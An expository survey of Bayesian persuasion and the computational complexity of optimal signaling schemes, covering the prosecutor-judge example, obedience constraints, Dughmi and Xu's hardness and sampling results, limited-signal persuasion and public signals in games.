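# Computationally bounded receivers and the complexity of optimal persuasion

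## Persuading a receiver with unlimited computing power

Bayesian persuasion is an economic model of influence through information alone. A sender knows or can find out something that bears on a decision, and a receiver makes the decision. The sender cannot pay the receiver, threaten her or change what any choice is worth to her; he can only choose what she learns before she decides. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, gave the model its standard form. They showed that a sender can benefit even when the receiver reasons perfectly and knows that he chose her information to influence her. In their leading example, he does twice as well as he would by telling her everything.

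Persuasion is part of a wider field called information design. Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, describe a designer who can commit to a way of informing the players of a game but cannot change the outcomes or dictate anyone's choices. In mechanism design, the older field, the designer takes the players' information as given and chooses the game. Economists have applied information design to school grades, bank stress tests, the placement of speed traps and the design of medical trials. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, traces the mathematics to the Cold War. Between 1966 and 1968, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency retained a group of economists, including Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. One of their concerns was that American conduct at a series of arms control conferences might reveal something about the American arsenal to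 the Russians. Aumann and Maschler solved an optimisation problem of the same form as the sender's, but for decades their solution remained confined to the theory of repeated games.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge, who must convict or acquit a defendant who is either guilty or innocent. The judge gets a payoff of 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, so she convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Before any evidence comes in, both believe the defendant is guilty with probability 30%, which is their shared prior.

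The prosecutor chooses an investigation by deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, and the law requires him to report the full outcome. Formally, the investigation is a signaling scheme, a rule that gives, for each state of the world, the probability of each signal the judge might see.

If the investigation reveals nothing, the judge still thinks guilt is 30% likely and acquits everyone. If it reveals everything, she convicts exactly the guilty, who are 30% of defendants. The prosecutor's best investigation lies between these extremes. It incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it incriminates 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. The judge convicts all 60, because an incriminated defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent. She acquits the other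 40, all of whom are innocent.

The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, but when she sees an incriminating report, she still has no better option than to convict.

To see that no investigation does better than 60%, write *g* for the probability that a guilty defendant gets an incriminating report and *i* for the probability that an innocent one does. The prosecutor's problem is then:

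maximise 0.3*g* + 0.7*i*

subject to 0.3*g* ≥ 0.7*i*, with *g* and *i* both between 0 and 1.

The prosecutor maximises the overall conviction rate, 0.3*g* + 0.7*i*, subject to a constraint from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. After an incriminating report, the judge's posterior probability of guilt is 0.3*g* / (0.3*g* + 0.7*i*), and she acquits if it is below one half. She therefore convicts only if 0.3*g* ≥ 0.7*i*. Raising *g* adds convictions and loosens this constraint, so the prosecutor sets *g* = 1. He then raises *i* until the constraint binds, at 0.7*i* = 0.3, or *i* = 3/7. The conviction rate is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. In each hundred defendants, 30 are guilty, so he can get at most 30 innocent ones convicted as well.

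Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that when the judge is indifferent, at exactly even odds, she does what the sender prefers. If she acquitted instead, the prosecutor would do almost as well, incriminating slightly fewer than three in seven of the innocent and winning convictions in just under 60% of cases.

The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's scheme. With no information, she would acquit everyone and be right 70 times in 100. Under the scheme, she correctly acquits 40 defendants and convicts 60, of whom about half are guilty, so she is again right 70 times. Full disclosure would have made her right every time. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the same result when a firm decides what sort of trial a customer may have before buying. The firm's best trial splits customers into those who are sure that the product is not for them and those who are just barely willing to buy, and the firm captures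 the entire consumer surplus.

Two features of the courtroom solution carry over to most persuasion problems. First, when the judge takes the action the prosecutor likes least, she is certain that it is correct. If she sometimes acquitted guilty defendants, he could send the incriminating signal in those cases too, which would also make that signal stronger evidence of guilt. Second, when she takes the action he wants, she is indifferent between it and the alternative. If she strictly preferred to convict, he could send the incriminating signal slightly more often when the defendant is innocent, and she would still convict.

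### Recommendations, obedience and the spread of beliefs

The courtroom has two states and two actions, but the method works for any finite number of either. A linear program is an optimisation problem in which the objective and all the constraints are sums of unknowns multiplied by fixed numbers. The sender's program has one unknown for every pair of a state and an action, namely the probability that the scheme recommends that action in that state. His objective is his expected payoff. The constraints that matter, the obedience constraints, are these: for every action *a* that the scheme may recommend, and every other action *b*,

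Σ μ(θ) · φ(θ,*a*) · [*r*(θ,*a*) − *r*(θ,*b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states θ, μ(θ) is the prior probability of a state, φ(θ,*a*) is the probability of recommending *a* in it, and *r* is the receiver's payoff. In words, a receiver who hears "take *a*" must not expect to gain by taking *b*. With *a* as conviction and *b* as acquittal, the bracket is 1 for a guilty defendant and −1 for an innocent one, and the formula collapses to 0.3*g* − 0.7*i* ≥ 0. (There is a matching constraint for the recommendation to acquit, which the prosecutor's scheme meets with plenty to spare.) The term comes from games with a mediator. The mediator picks a joint plan and tells each player only his own part, and the condition, as *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility* presents it, is that each player does best by doing as he is told if he expects the others to do the same. Computer scientists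 often speak of persuasiveness instead.

The program assumes that the sender only recommends actions. He loses nothing by this restriction, even though real evidence, such as fingerprints or testimony, is more detailed. Suppose an investigation can produce a fingerprint match, an eyewitness identification or neither, and the judge convicts on either of the first two. The sender can instead report "convict" in both cases. If the fingerprint would have left her 80% sure of guilt and the eyewitness 50% sure, this report leaves her somewhere in between, and she convicts at every belief in that range. In general, an action that is best after each of several signals is also best after a report that merges them, because expected payoffs are weighted averages. The merged scheme therefore produces the same verdicts with the same probabilities in every state, and neither side's payoff changes. Repeating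 this step for every action turns any scheme into one that uses at most one signal per action.

This is a version of the revelation principle. In a lecture published by the Nobel Prize (2018), Roger Myerson says that many economists found the principle independently, and he lists papers from 1977 to 1981. The original principle describes what a designer can achieve when he must get players to reveal their private information, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's version is about information that the sender creates. The merging step requires a receiver who responds correctly to every signal, including the merged one. A person who would convict on either a fingerprint or an eyewitness's testimony might well refuse if she were only told to convict, so the argument gives no guarantee for her.

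We can also describe the problem in terms of beliefs. Each signal moves the receiver to some posterior, and Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors, weighted by how often they occur, average to the prior. In the courtroom, the judge's probability of guilt goes to 0 in 40% of cases and to 0.5 in 60%, and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Splitting 100 defendants into piles does not change how many of them are guilty, so if one pile has a higher share of guilty people than the whole, another must have a lower one. This is also why a prosecutor who claims guilt in every case cannot change the judge's belief. He puts all the defendants in one pile, and 30% of them are guilty.

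Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can produce any finite distribution of posteriors that averages to the prior. In each state, the sender sends a signal with probability equal to the signal's posterior for that state, times the signal's overall probability, divided by the state's prior probability. An innocent defendant therefore receives the incriminating report with probability 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7 = 3/7, as before.

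The sender's problem can then be solved by plotting his payoff against the receiver's belief. In the courtroom, the graph is flat at 0 for beliefs below one half and jumps to 1 from there on. Since he can mix beliefs in any proportions that average to the prior, he can reach any point on a straight line between two points of the graph. The line from belief 0 (payoff 0) to belief 0.5 (payoff 1) has a height of 0.6 at the prior of 0.3. The upper envelope of all such lines is called the concave closure, and its height at the prior is the most he can obtain. He therefore gains nothing from providing information if his payoff graph is concave, for instance when the two sides' payoffs always sum to zero, and he should reveal everything if it is convex, as when their payoffs are identical.

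### What the receiver has to know and compute

In Kamenica's account, the sender first chooses a scheme, and the receiver sees which one he chose. Nature then draws the state, the scheme generates a signal from it, and the receiver sees the signal and acts. Kamenica calls the receiver's part "mechanical". She does not play strategically against the sender or need to guess his motives, because she knows from the scheme what each signal means.

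This result depends on commitment, meaning that the sender must follow the scheme he has announced. Otherwise, a prosecutor who always wants a conviction would report guilt in every case, and the judge would ignore his reports. Economists call communication without commitment cheap talk. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend the assumption in their example by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, the 1963 US Supreme Court ruling that requires prosecutors to disclose material evidence favouring the accused. A school that publishes its grading policy is bound in a similar way. For automated senders, Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* suggests publishing the scheme's source code and letting receivers audit it over time. The model is useful even without commitment, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's payoff from the best scheme is the most he could get from a rational receiver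 in any communication game. This payoff, 0.6 in the courtroom example, is the classical optimum, and it is the natural benchmark for a sender who faces any other kind of receiver.

The assumptions about the receiver are stronger than the small example suggests. She knows the sender's scheme, that is, the exact probability of every signal in every state, and she shares the sender's prior. When she sees a signal, she computes the posterior without error and finds her best action, using no time or effort. The judge only has to compute one fraction and make one comparison. But if the state consists of 30 separate true-or-false facts, there are more than a billion possible states, and a receiver who applies Bayes' rule directly has to add up a billion terms to interpret a single signal.

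If the sender solves the linear program and recommends an action, such as "convict", the receiver can comply without calculating anything, provided the obedience constraints hold. To check that they hold, she has to sum over all the states, even if there are a billion. Otherwise she has to trust that someone else has done so.

The receiver's unlimited computing power also protects her. A perfect Bayesian can always ignore the signal and do what she would have done anyway, so on average the signal never leaves her worse off. Kamenica and Gentzkow end by suggesting that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may play a role. If a judge took every report of guilt at face value, for example, the prosecutor would report guilt every time and win every case, and her just verdicts would fall from 70 in 100 to 30. A judge who could not make sense of the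 reports would keep her prior and acquit everyone, so the prosecutor would win nothing. A bounded receiver, one who cannot carry out every computation that ideal updating and choice require, may therefore be better for the sender than a Bayesian, or much worse.

### How hard a computation can be

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time, and is usually called efficient, if that number grows at most as a fixed power of the input's length. Comparing every pair in a list of 60 items takes fewer than 3,600 steps. Trying every subset of the same list takes 2 to the power 60 steps, or more than 36 years at a billion steps a second, and each further item doubles the time. Linear programs can be solved efficiently, provided that the program itself is of reasonable size.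 With 10 actions and 1,000 states, the sender's program has 10,000 unknowns, which is routine. If the state consists of 30 independent facts, it has billions.

Some problems have no known polynomial-time algorithm, and most researchers believe that none exists. Kamenica gives the example of a travelling salesman who wants to know whether he can visit a given set of cities and get home in less than a given number of miles. A proposed route is quick to check by adding up the distances, but finding one may mean searching through an enormous number of candidates. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check. The salesman's problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for it would yield a fast method for all of them.

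Counting the solutions to a problem is at least as hard as deciding whether one exists. Counting the routes that come in under the limit belongs to the class #P (pronounced "sharp P"), and a #P-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in that class. These problems matter for persuasion because computing a probability often amounts to counting. For example, an auditor might have 60 invoices, each false with probability one half independently of the others, and want the probability that the false ones total more than a million dollars. That probability is the number of subsets of the invoices that total more than a million dollars, divided by 2 to the power 60. Computing such a probability exactly is #P-hard if the amounts can have arbitrarily many digits.

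She could settle for estimating the probability by simulating 2,500 random sets of false invoices and counting how many exceed the million. Her estimate would be within about two percentage points of the truth 19 times out of 20. Whether that is accurate enough depends on how close the sender has left her to the point where her decision changes. The best scheme in the courtroom leaves the judge at exactly even odds, where the smallest error could change the verdict. A prosecutor who allowed for errors of two points would have to aim for a posterior of 52%, and his conviction rate would fall from 60% to a little under 58%.

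An approximation scheme for an optimisation problem is a family of algorithms, one for each margin of error, that get within that margin of the best answer. For example, loading a lorry with the most valuable cargo under a weight limit is NP-hard, but an algorithm can approximate the best load by rounding each item's value down to a multiple of some unit. With a coarse enough unit, there are few enough possible totals to go through them all, recording the lightest load for each. Rounding loses a little value per item, and a finer unit makes the loss as small as required. The running time grows polynomially in both the number of items and the reciprocal of the error, so this is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). A polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS) needs polynomial time only for each fixed error, and the exponent may rise steeply as the error shrinks. A running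 time of *n* to the power 1/ε, where ε is the error, is *n*¹⁰ at an error of 10% and *n*¹⁰⁰ at 1%. A quasi-polynomial-time approximation scheme (QPTAS) takes slightly more than polynomial time, typically *n* to a power that grows with the logarithm of *n*.

This kind of hardness is worst-case. An NP-hard problem can have many easy instances, so a hardness proof does not show that any particular judge faces a difficult one. The sender can also face a hard problem. Dughmi and Xu (2015), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that the sender's problem can be #P-hard when the receiver has many actions to choose from, even though the receiver is a perfect Bayesian.

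### Three receivers

Three kinds of receiver recur in work on persuasion. The first, standard in economics, is a Bayesian who has a prior, knows the scheme and computes without limit, like the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example. The second, from complexity theory, is the polynomial-time referee, a procedure that reads the arguments of one or more provers and must decide who is right in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the question. The provers may have unlimited computing power and opposite aims, and the referee usually has no prior over the answers. Theorists want it to decide every question correctly, with high probability if it may toss coins, and they study how hard a question it can settle with the provers' help. The third, used in research on debate between AI systems, is a human judge, or a language model standing in for one, who has limited time and skill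 and hears arguments about matters on which the debaters know more. Nobody can write down this judge's updating rule, so researchers run experiments and count how often the judge reaches the right answer. Economists study what the sender can gain from the receiver, while theorists of refereed games and researchers on debate study whether the receiver reaches the truth. A sender can gain without helping the receiver reach the truth. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor wins twice as many convictions as he would by disclosing everything, but the judge is right exactly as often as with no information from him.

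## Recommending one of many actions

The prosecutor in the courtroom example had only two verdicts to choose between when making a recommendation. A stockbroker who recommends one of ten stocks, or a retailer who puts one product at the top of a page, has many more possibilities to consider. The receiver is still an ideal Bayesian, so the only hard computation is the sender's problem of working out what to recommend.

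Dughmi and Xu illustrate the problem with an investor who must buy one of two stocks. Each stock is independently low, moderate or high, with equal probability. In the short term, a low stock earns nothing, a moderate one earns 1 + ε for some tiny ε > 0, and a high one earns 2. The investor cares only about these returns. Her financial adviser cares about long-term returns, which are 1 for a moderate stock and 0 for the others. If he tells her everything, she buys a high stock whenever there is one, so she gets a moderate stock in three of the nine equally likely cases. If he tells her nothing, she picks blindly and also gets a moderate stock a third of the time.

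His best scheme is to recommend a moderate stock if there is one and otherwise pick at random, so he recommends a moderate stock in five cases out of nine. On average, the stock he recommends earns the investor 1 + 5ε/9 and the other earns 1 + ε/9, so she follows his advice. With ten such stocks, she buys a moderate one 98% of the time under the same rule, but less than 2% of the time under full disclosure.

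### The size of the linear program

That rule can be stated in one sentence, but the sender's linear program for finding it grows exponentially with the number of stocks. A state now lists the type (low, moderate or high) of every stock, and the program has one unknown per state and action. Two stocks therefore give 9 states and 18 unknowns. Ten stocks give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 states and 590,490 unknowns, and twenty give about 3.5 billion states and 70 billion unknowns.

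The description of the problem grows much more slowly than the number of states. For each type of each action, it lists a probability, the sender's payoff and the receiver's payoff, so ten actions with three types each require 90 numbers. An efficient algorithm has to be fast relative to the length of that list, and writing out a full scheme, which covers every state, would take too long. Dughmi and Xu therefore look for an algorithm that takes the actual state and produces a recommendation with the right probabilities, without writing out what it would recommend in the other states. Whether one exists depends on what the sender knows about the prior.

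### Identical actions and an auction

Suppose first that the payoffs of the actions are independent draws from the same distribution, as with the two stocks. An optimal scheme might still favour the first stock over the second. But the stocks are interchangeable, so the sender could relabel them at random each time before running the scheme and do equally well. The resulting scheme is still optimal and obedient, and it treats all *n* actions alike, recommending each with probability 1/*n*.

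This symmetry shrinks the problem enormously. Let *q*ⱼ be the probability that an action has type *j*, and let *x*ⱼ be the probability that a given action has type *j* and the sender recommends it. If *s*ⱼ and *r*ⱼ are the sender's and receiver's payoffs from type *j*, the problem becomes:

maximise *n* · Σ *s*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

subject to *n* · Σ *r*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≥ Σ *r*ⱼ*q*ⱼ.

All the obedience constraints reduce to one, which requires the receiver to do at least as well by obeying as by choosing blindly. The problem now has one unknown per type, or three in the stock example.

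The remaining difficulty is that some values of *x* are impossible. The adviser would like to recommend every moderate stock, but he can recommend only one when both are moderate. Dughmi and Xu noticed that auction theorists had already solved this part. The actions correspond to bidders for a single item, and recommending an action corresponds to awarding it the item. The economist Kim Border had worked out which winning probabilities an auction can give to each type of bidder. For any set of types, the chance that the winner comes from the set cannot exceed the chance that at least one bidder does. Border proved that this necessary condition is also sufficient. The chance of recommending a moderate stock can therefore be at most 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, which the adviser achieves.

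With *m* types there are 2ᵐ sets to check, but after sorting the types by their winning probability it is enough to check *m* of them. The ellipsoid method can solve a linear program with a huge number of constraints if a fast procedure can find a violated constraint for any infeasible candidate, so it finds the best *x* in time polynomial in *n* and *m*. An algorithm from auction theory then turns *x* into a rule for choosing the winner in any state, and the sender recommends that winner. The method requires the sender's goal to treat all the actions alike. Dughmi and Xu prove that maximising an arbitrary linear objective over the schemes for such actions is #P-hard, even if there are only two types.

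They also give a much simpler scheme without Border's condition. The sender solves a small linear program whose only constraints are that each *x*ⱼ is at most *q*ⱼ and that the *x*ⱼ add up to 1/*n*. He then labels each action "high" or "low" separately, giving an action of type *j* the high label with probability *x*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ. The receiver takes any action with a high label. In the stock example, the sender gives a high label to every moderate stock and to one in four of the others. At least one of the two stocks has a high label three times in four, and a stock with that label is moderate two times in three, so he succeeds half the time, compared with 5/9 for the best scheme. In general, at least one action gets a high label with probability 1 − (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as *n* grows. The sender therefore gets at least that fraction of the optimum, provided that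 his payoffs are never negative. Because he labels each action separately, ten analysts who each follow one stock could run the scheme without talking to one another.

### Actions that differ

The symmetry argument fails when each action has its own payoff distribution, as real stocks do, even if the payoffs are still independent. The sender then has to satisfy a separate obedience constraint for each ordered pair of actions, or 90 for ten actions. To check that the receiver would not switch from the third stock to the seventh, the sender must know what a recommendation of the third reveals about the seventh, but the auction analogy tracks only the winner's type.

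In this case, Dughmi and Xu proved that computing the sender's best expected payoff is #P-hard. They build persuasion problems that contain the calculation of a list's Khintchine constant, which is itself #P-hard to compute. The constant is the average absolute value of the sum of the numbers in the list when each is given a random plus or minus sign. The receiver has one safe action, which gives her nothing and gives the sender a small bonus, and *n* risky actions, on which the sender loses whatever she gains. Each risky action has two equally likely payoffs. Since the sender never wants to help her choose among the risky actions, he needs only two signals, "take the safe action" and "take a risky one". The bonus is so small that he sends the safe signal only as often as he can without losing anything on the other signal. How often that is depends on which ways of splitting the 2ⁿ states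 into two equally likely halves are possible. An algorithm that could always compute this frequency would also yield the Khintchine constant.

The proof requires the bonus to be exponentially small. In these problems, a sender who reveals nothing gets −1/2, because the receiver takes a risky action worth 1/2 to her on average. The best scheme improves on this by less than the bonus, so revealing nothing is within a negligible distance of optimal. The theorem therefore shows that finding the exact optimal value is hard, but not that approximately optimal persuasion is hard.

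The theorem also leaves open whether the sender could carry out an optimal scheme without knowing his expected payoff from it. Dughmi points out that in some simple auction settings, the seller's best expected revenue is #P-hard to compute, yet Myerson's optimal auction is easy to run for any particular set of bids. In his 2017 survey, he listed the corresponding question for persuasion as open. He suggested that a positive answer would probably reveal some simple structure in optimal persuasion, since the theorem rules out methods that compute the whole scheme through a linear program like Border's.

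### A prior known only through samples

A sender may have no formula for the prior, only a simulator or a large file of past cases from which he can draw random states. The payoffs of different actions may also be correlated in any way. Dughmi and Xu give an algorithm for this case too. The sender observes the true state, draws many other states at random, and shuffles the true one in among them. He then solves the ordinary linear program as if these were the only states and all were equally likely, and makes the recommendation that the solution gives for the true state.

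The receiver has good reason to follow the recommendation. From her point of view, the true state is equally likely to be any of those in the shuffled pile. The program relaxes the obedience constraints by only ε, so obeying gives her, on average over the pile, a payoff within ε of what her best action would give. The sender's payoff is also within ε of the classical optimum. The difficulty in the proof is that a sample contains too few cases to test recommendations that the optimal scheme makes very rarely. Dughmi and Xu replace these with honest advice about the receiver's best action, which satisfies the obedience constraints on any sample and lowers the sender's payoff only slightly.

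The running time is polynomial in the number of actions and in 1/ε, and it does not depend on the number of states. The algorithm may still be impractical. For payoffs between −1 and 1, the number of samples that the proof calls for is 256*n*²/ε⁴ times the logarithm of 4*n*/ε. With ten actions and an error of 0.1, this is about 1.5 billion, far more than the 59,049 states that ten actions with three types each would have. Sampling has the advantage by thirty actions, where there are some 206 trillion states and the formula gives 16 billion samples. (Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, as the formula is only an upper bound.)

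Dughmi and Xu show that an algorithm that relies on samples must relax both the sender's payoff and the receiver's obedience, whatever its computing power. In their example, a city wants a commuter to walk. She strongly prefers walking when it is sunny and prefers driving by a tiny margin, δ, when it rains. If it always rains, she never obeys a recommendation to walk. If it is sunny with probability 2δ/(1 + 2δ), she obeys even if the city recommends walking every day. With δ at 0.001, this means sun about one day in 500, and a city that draws 100 weather reports will see only rain about four times in five. It then cannot tell which climate it is in, so if it insists on perfect obedience, it must stop recommending walking and lose the whole payoff it might have had. For any fixed number of samples, a small enough δ creates the same problem. A similar example, with a rare state that may or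 may not exist, rules out an algorithm that achieves the exact optimum while relaxing only obedience.

This impossibility result depends on the odd assumption that the receiver knows the climate exactly while the sender has only samples. If the commuter learned about the weather from the same reports, she would share the city's uncertainty. The city's relaxed scheme also harms her very little, since walking in the rain is only 0.001 worse for her than driving.

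### Fewer signals than actions

A sender who recommends actions may need a signal for each one, but letter grades, star ratings and traffic-light labels have only a few values. *Persuasion with Limited Communication* (Dughmi, Kempe and Qiang, 2018) shows that when the number of signals is capped, it is NP-hard to get within any constant factor of the sender's best payoff. Unlike the #P-hardness result, this holds even when the sender has a short, explicit list of states, for which the program without a cap is easy to solve. With a cap, the sender must also choose which actions to recommend, and the number of possible choices grows very quickly.

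The proof by Dughmi and colleagues uses a guessing game, described here in terms of committees. Chance picks one committee from a list, and the receiver names either a committee or a person. If she names the right committee, she gets 1 and the sender gets nothing. If she names a person who sits on the chosen committee, they each get 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of committees that person belongs to. The sender would like to tell her that the committee is one of Ann's, with all of Ann's committees equally likely. Naming Ann then gives her 1/*d* for certain, and naming one of Ann's committees gives her 1 with probability 1/*d*, so she is willing to name Ann. With a cap of *M* signals, he can build such messages around *M* − 1 people and use the last signal for all other cases. He wants people whose committees overlap as little as possible. Choosing them resembles finding a large group of people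 no two of whom know each other. That problem is NP-hard even to approximate, and the proof reduces it to the sender's.

A cap on the number of signals can cause the sender a large loss even when his best scheme is easy to compute. Consider a seller who must set a price for a buyer whose value for the item is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on up to 1,024. The sender knows the buyer's value and wants the seller to earn as much as possible. A seller who knew every buyer's value would charge that value and earn 6 on average. Without any information, she can earn at most 1, and with *M* signals at most *M*. Two signals therefore lose at least two-thirds of the revenue. The best scheme is easy to compute because it sorts buyers into consecutive bands of value. Dughmi and colleagues show that the sender needs far fewer signals if he cares instead about the combined gains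 of buyer and seller. To get within a fixed percentage of the best result, the number of signals need only grow with the logarithm of the number of possible values.

Gradwohl, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication*, found that the general problem becomes easier when the payoffs have more structure. They first consider symmetric payoffs, where every reordering of the actions is equally likely. Examples include identical independent actions and a known set of products in random order. Suppose that a consumer faces three products that look alike to her. One gives the retailer a payoff of 1 and her 0, one gives her 1 and him 0, and the third gives both of them 0. If he always recommended his favourite, she would avoid whatever he recommended. If he recommends his favourite two times in three and hers the rest of the time, she has a one-in-three chance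 of getting her favourite whether she obeys or switches, so she is willing to obey. He does equally well with only two signals. He can consider just the first two products on the shelf, recommending his favourite if it is there and hers if it is not, and he still sells his favourite two times in three.

In the worst case, a sender limited to *k* signals on *n* symmetric actions gets only *k*/*n* of the payoff he would get without the limit. For example, suppose exactly one of ten products pays him anything and the consumer does not care which she buys. With three signals, he can recommend only three of the products, and the one he wants her to buy is among them 30% of the time.

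For symmetric payoffs, Gradwohl and colleagues can compute the best capped scheme exactly in polynomial time, provided that certain probabilities are easy to compute, as they are for several common kinds of prior. Since there is only one obedience constraint, the sender should trade his payoff against the receiver's at the same rate in every state. If he gave up more of his own payoff per unit of hers in one state than in another, he could raise his expected payoff by shifting some of her gains to the second state. He therefore fixes a weight λ and, in each state, recommends the action that maximizes his payoff plus λ times hers, with suitable probabilities when there is a tie. The algorithm finds λ by trying the rates that pairs of types can produce. Dughmi had asked whether optimal persuasion follows any simple rule of thumb, even for identical independent actions, and this method comes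 close to one for symmetric payoffs.

When the actions are independent but have different distributions, the sender can compute a scheme that earns a constant fraction of the best payoff possible with a limited number of signals. The fraction is at least 37.5% with two signals (less an arbitrarily small error) and rises towards 63% as the number of signals grows. This guarantee holds if, after every signal of the optimal scheme, the receiver expects at least as much as her best action would have given her before any advice, as happens when that action is a safe option with a known payoff. The guarantee also applies when there are as many signals as actions, so if the condition is met, a sender who cannot compute his exact optimum can still secure a good part of it.

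### A receiver whose preferences are unknown

Every scheme so far assumes that the sender knows what each action is worth to the receiver. But an adviser may know only that his client is probably cautious. Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion Meets Mechanism Design*, consider a receiver whose payoffs depend on a private type, where the sender knows only how likely each type is. They cite an earlier result that the sender's problem is then NP-hard to approximate within any constant factor. The same signal may lead a cautious client to buy bonds and a bold one to buy shares, so the sender has to plan a reaction for every type at once, and the linear program grows exponentially with the number of types. With three actions and ten types, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of reactions, even if there are only two states.

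Their remedy is to ask the receiver for her type. Before observing the state, the sender offers a menu with one signaling scheme for each type, and the receiver gets signals from the scheme for the type she reports. Honesty must be at least as good for her as lying, even if she lies and then disobeys the recommendation. For example, a bold client who has claimed to be cautious can reinterpret advice meant for cautious clients. The linear program for finding the best menu therefore has to consider her best response to each recommendation after each possible lie. Each of these conditions compares only two types, rather than all ten. With two states, three actions and ten types, we can write the program with 60 probabilities and 270 auxiliary unknowns. Castiglioni and colleagues prove that a linear program of polynomial size always finds the best menu.

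The best menu is worth at least as much to the sender as the best single scheme, because he could put the same scheme in every slot. It is also much easier to find. But a menu does not solve the original problem, because a sender who cannot question his audience, such as one who puts up a billboard, still needs a single scheme for everyone. A menu also gives the receiver more to do, since she has to work out what each of ten schemes would be worth to her and choose one. An ideal Bayesian can do this effortlessly, but a real client might choose badly or not answer at all.

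### What hardness means for a real sender

These hardness results concern worst cases, but a sender usually has one instance to solve. A program with 590,490 unknowns is large, but commercial solvers handle programs of this size. The instances in the proofs are also unusual. Few real advising problems encode the Khintchine constant, and in the #P-hardness proof a sender who says nothing already does almost as well as possible.

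The results on capped signals and unknown types are harder to dismiss, because they show that unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee any fixed share of the optimum on every instance. This matters to a company that writes persuasion software for thousands of clients, which needs a method that works on instances nobody has examined in advance. An efficient method can still do well on the instances that actually come up, particularly if they are close to symmetric or if the software can ask people what they want, but a worst-case theorem cannot show how often this happens.

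Hardness weakens the economic assumption that a sender with many varied actions will reach the classical optimum exactly. But the receiver may not benefit much when the sender falls short. If the adviser labels the two stocks separately instead of using his best scheme, his payoff falls by a tenth, from 5/9 to 1/2. The investor earns about 1 on average either way, and would earn about 1.44 if he told her everything.

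## One public signal for several receivers

An adviser with one client can choose his words to suit her. If he writes a newsletter instead, every subscriber reads the same words and draws her own conclusion, so he can no longer tell different people different things. With one client he needed at most one signal per action, but 30 subscribers who each decide whether to buy can respond to a signal in 2³⁰ different ways, more than a billion, even if all of them are perfect Bayesians.

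The receivers may also affect one another's payoffs, in which case a signal changes how they play a game. In *On the Hardness of Signaling* (2018, first presented in 2014), Dughmi gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma with an uncertain reward for cooperating. The reward is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3, and both players cooperate if they expect it to be at least 1. If the sender tells them nothing, they expect 0 and defect. If he tells them everything, they cooperate a third of the time. He does best by announcing only whether the reward is above −1. When it is, they expect 1 on average, so they cooperate two-thirds of the time.

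### Hiding a weak point in a network

In many games, even finding an equilibrium is hard, which makes it hard for a sender to predict how the players will behave. Dughmi avoided this problem by studying two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. For any shared belief, a linear program finds an equilibrium quickly, and all equilibria give the same payoffs. The sender wants to raise one player's payoff. If he could speak to the players separately, planning would be easy, because a result of Marcin Peski's shows that he should tell the favoured player as much as possible and the opponent as little as possible. A public signal reaches both players, so he has to find information that helps the favoured player more than the opponent.

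Dughmi's main example is an attack on a network of computers. One computer, chosen at random, is vulnerable. The attacker picks a computer and gains 1 if it has a link to the vulnerable one. The defender guards one computer. The attacker loses a penalty if the guarded computer is the vulnerable one, and loses the same penalty again if it is the one the attacker picked. Suppose there are a million computers, each pair has a link with probability one half, and the penalty is 3⅓. If the sender reveals nothing, the attacker finds a link about half the time and the defender can only guess which computer to guard, so the attacker gets about 0.5. If the sender reveals the vulnerable computer, the defender guards it and the attacker gets −2⅓.

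Suppose the network contains 500 computers that are all linked to one another, and the sender announces that the vulnerable computer is among them. The attacker picks one of the 500 at random and almost certainly finds a link. The defender can guard only one of them, which lowers the attacker's payoff by about 0.013 on average, to about 0.985. The sender should therefore sort the computers into groups that are densely linked and too large to guard.

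### The planted clique assumption

A clique is a group whose members are all linked to one another. In the planted clique problem, someone builds a random network by tossing a coin for each pair, then secretly chooses *k* members and links them all to one another. The task is to find the chosen group. A random network of a million computers has no natural clique larger than about 40, so a planted one of 500 is unmistakable once found. It is hard to find because each member gains only about 250 links, while the number of links per computer varies by chance by about 500 in either direction.

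Trying every group of 20 would find the clique. Only about one outsider in the million would have links to all 20 by chance, so any 20 members of the clique are enough to identify the rest. But there are more than 10¹⁰⁰ groups of 20, and this search takes quasi-polynomial time. Polynomial-time algorithms are known only for cliques of at least the order of √*n* members, or 1,000 here.

Dughmi assumes that for some clique size between log² *n* and √*n*, no randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds the clique with any fixed probability of success. Nobody has proved this, but he cites proofs that several broad families of algorithms fail. The assumption is of a stronger kind than P ≠ NP, because it concerns typical random networks rather than worst cases.

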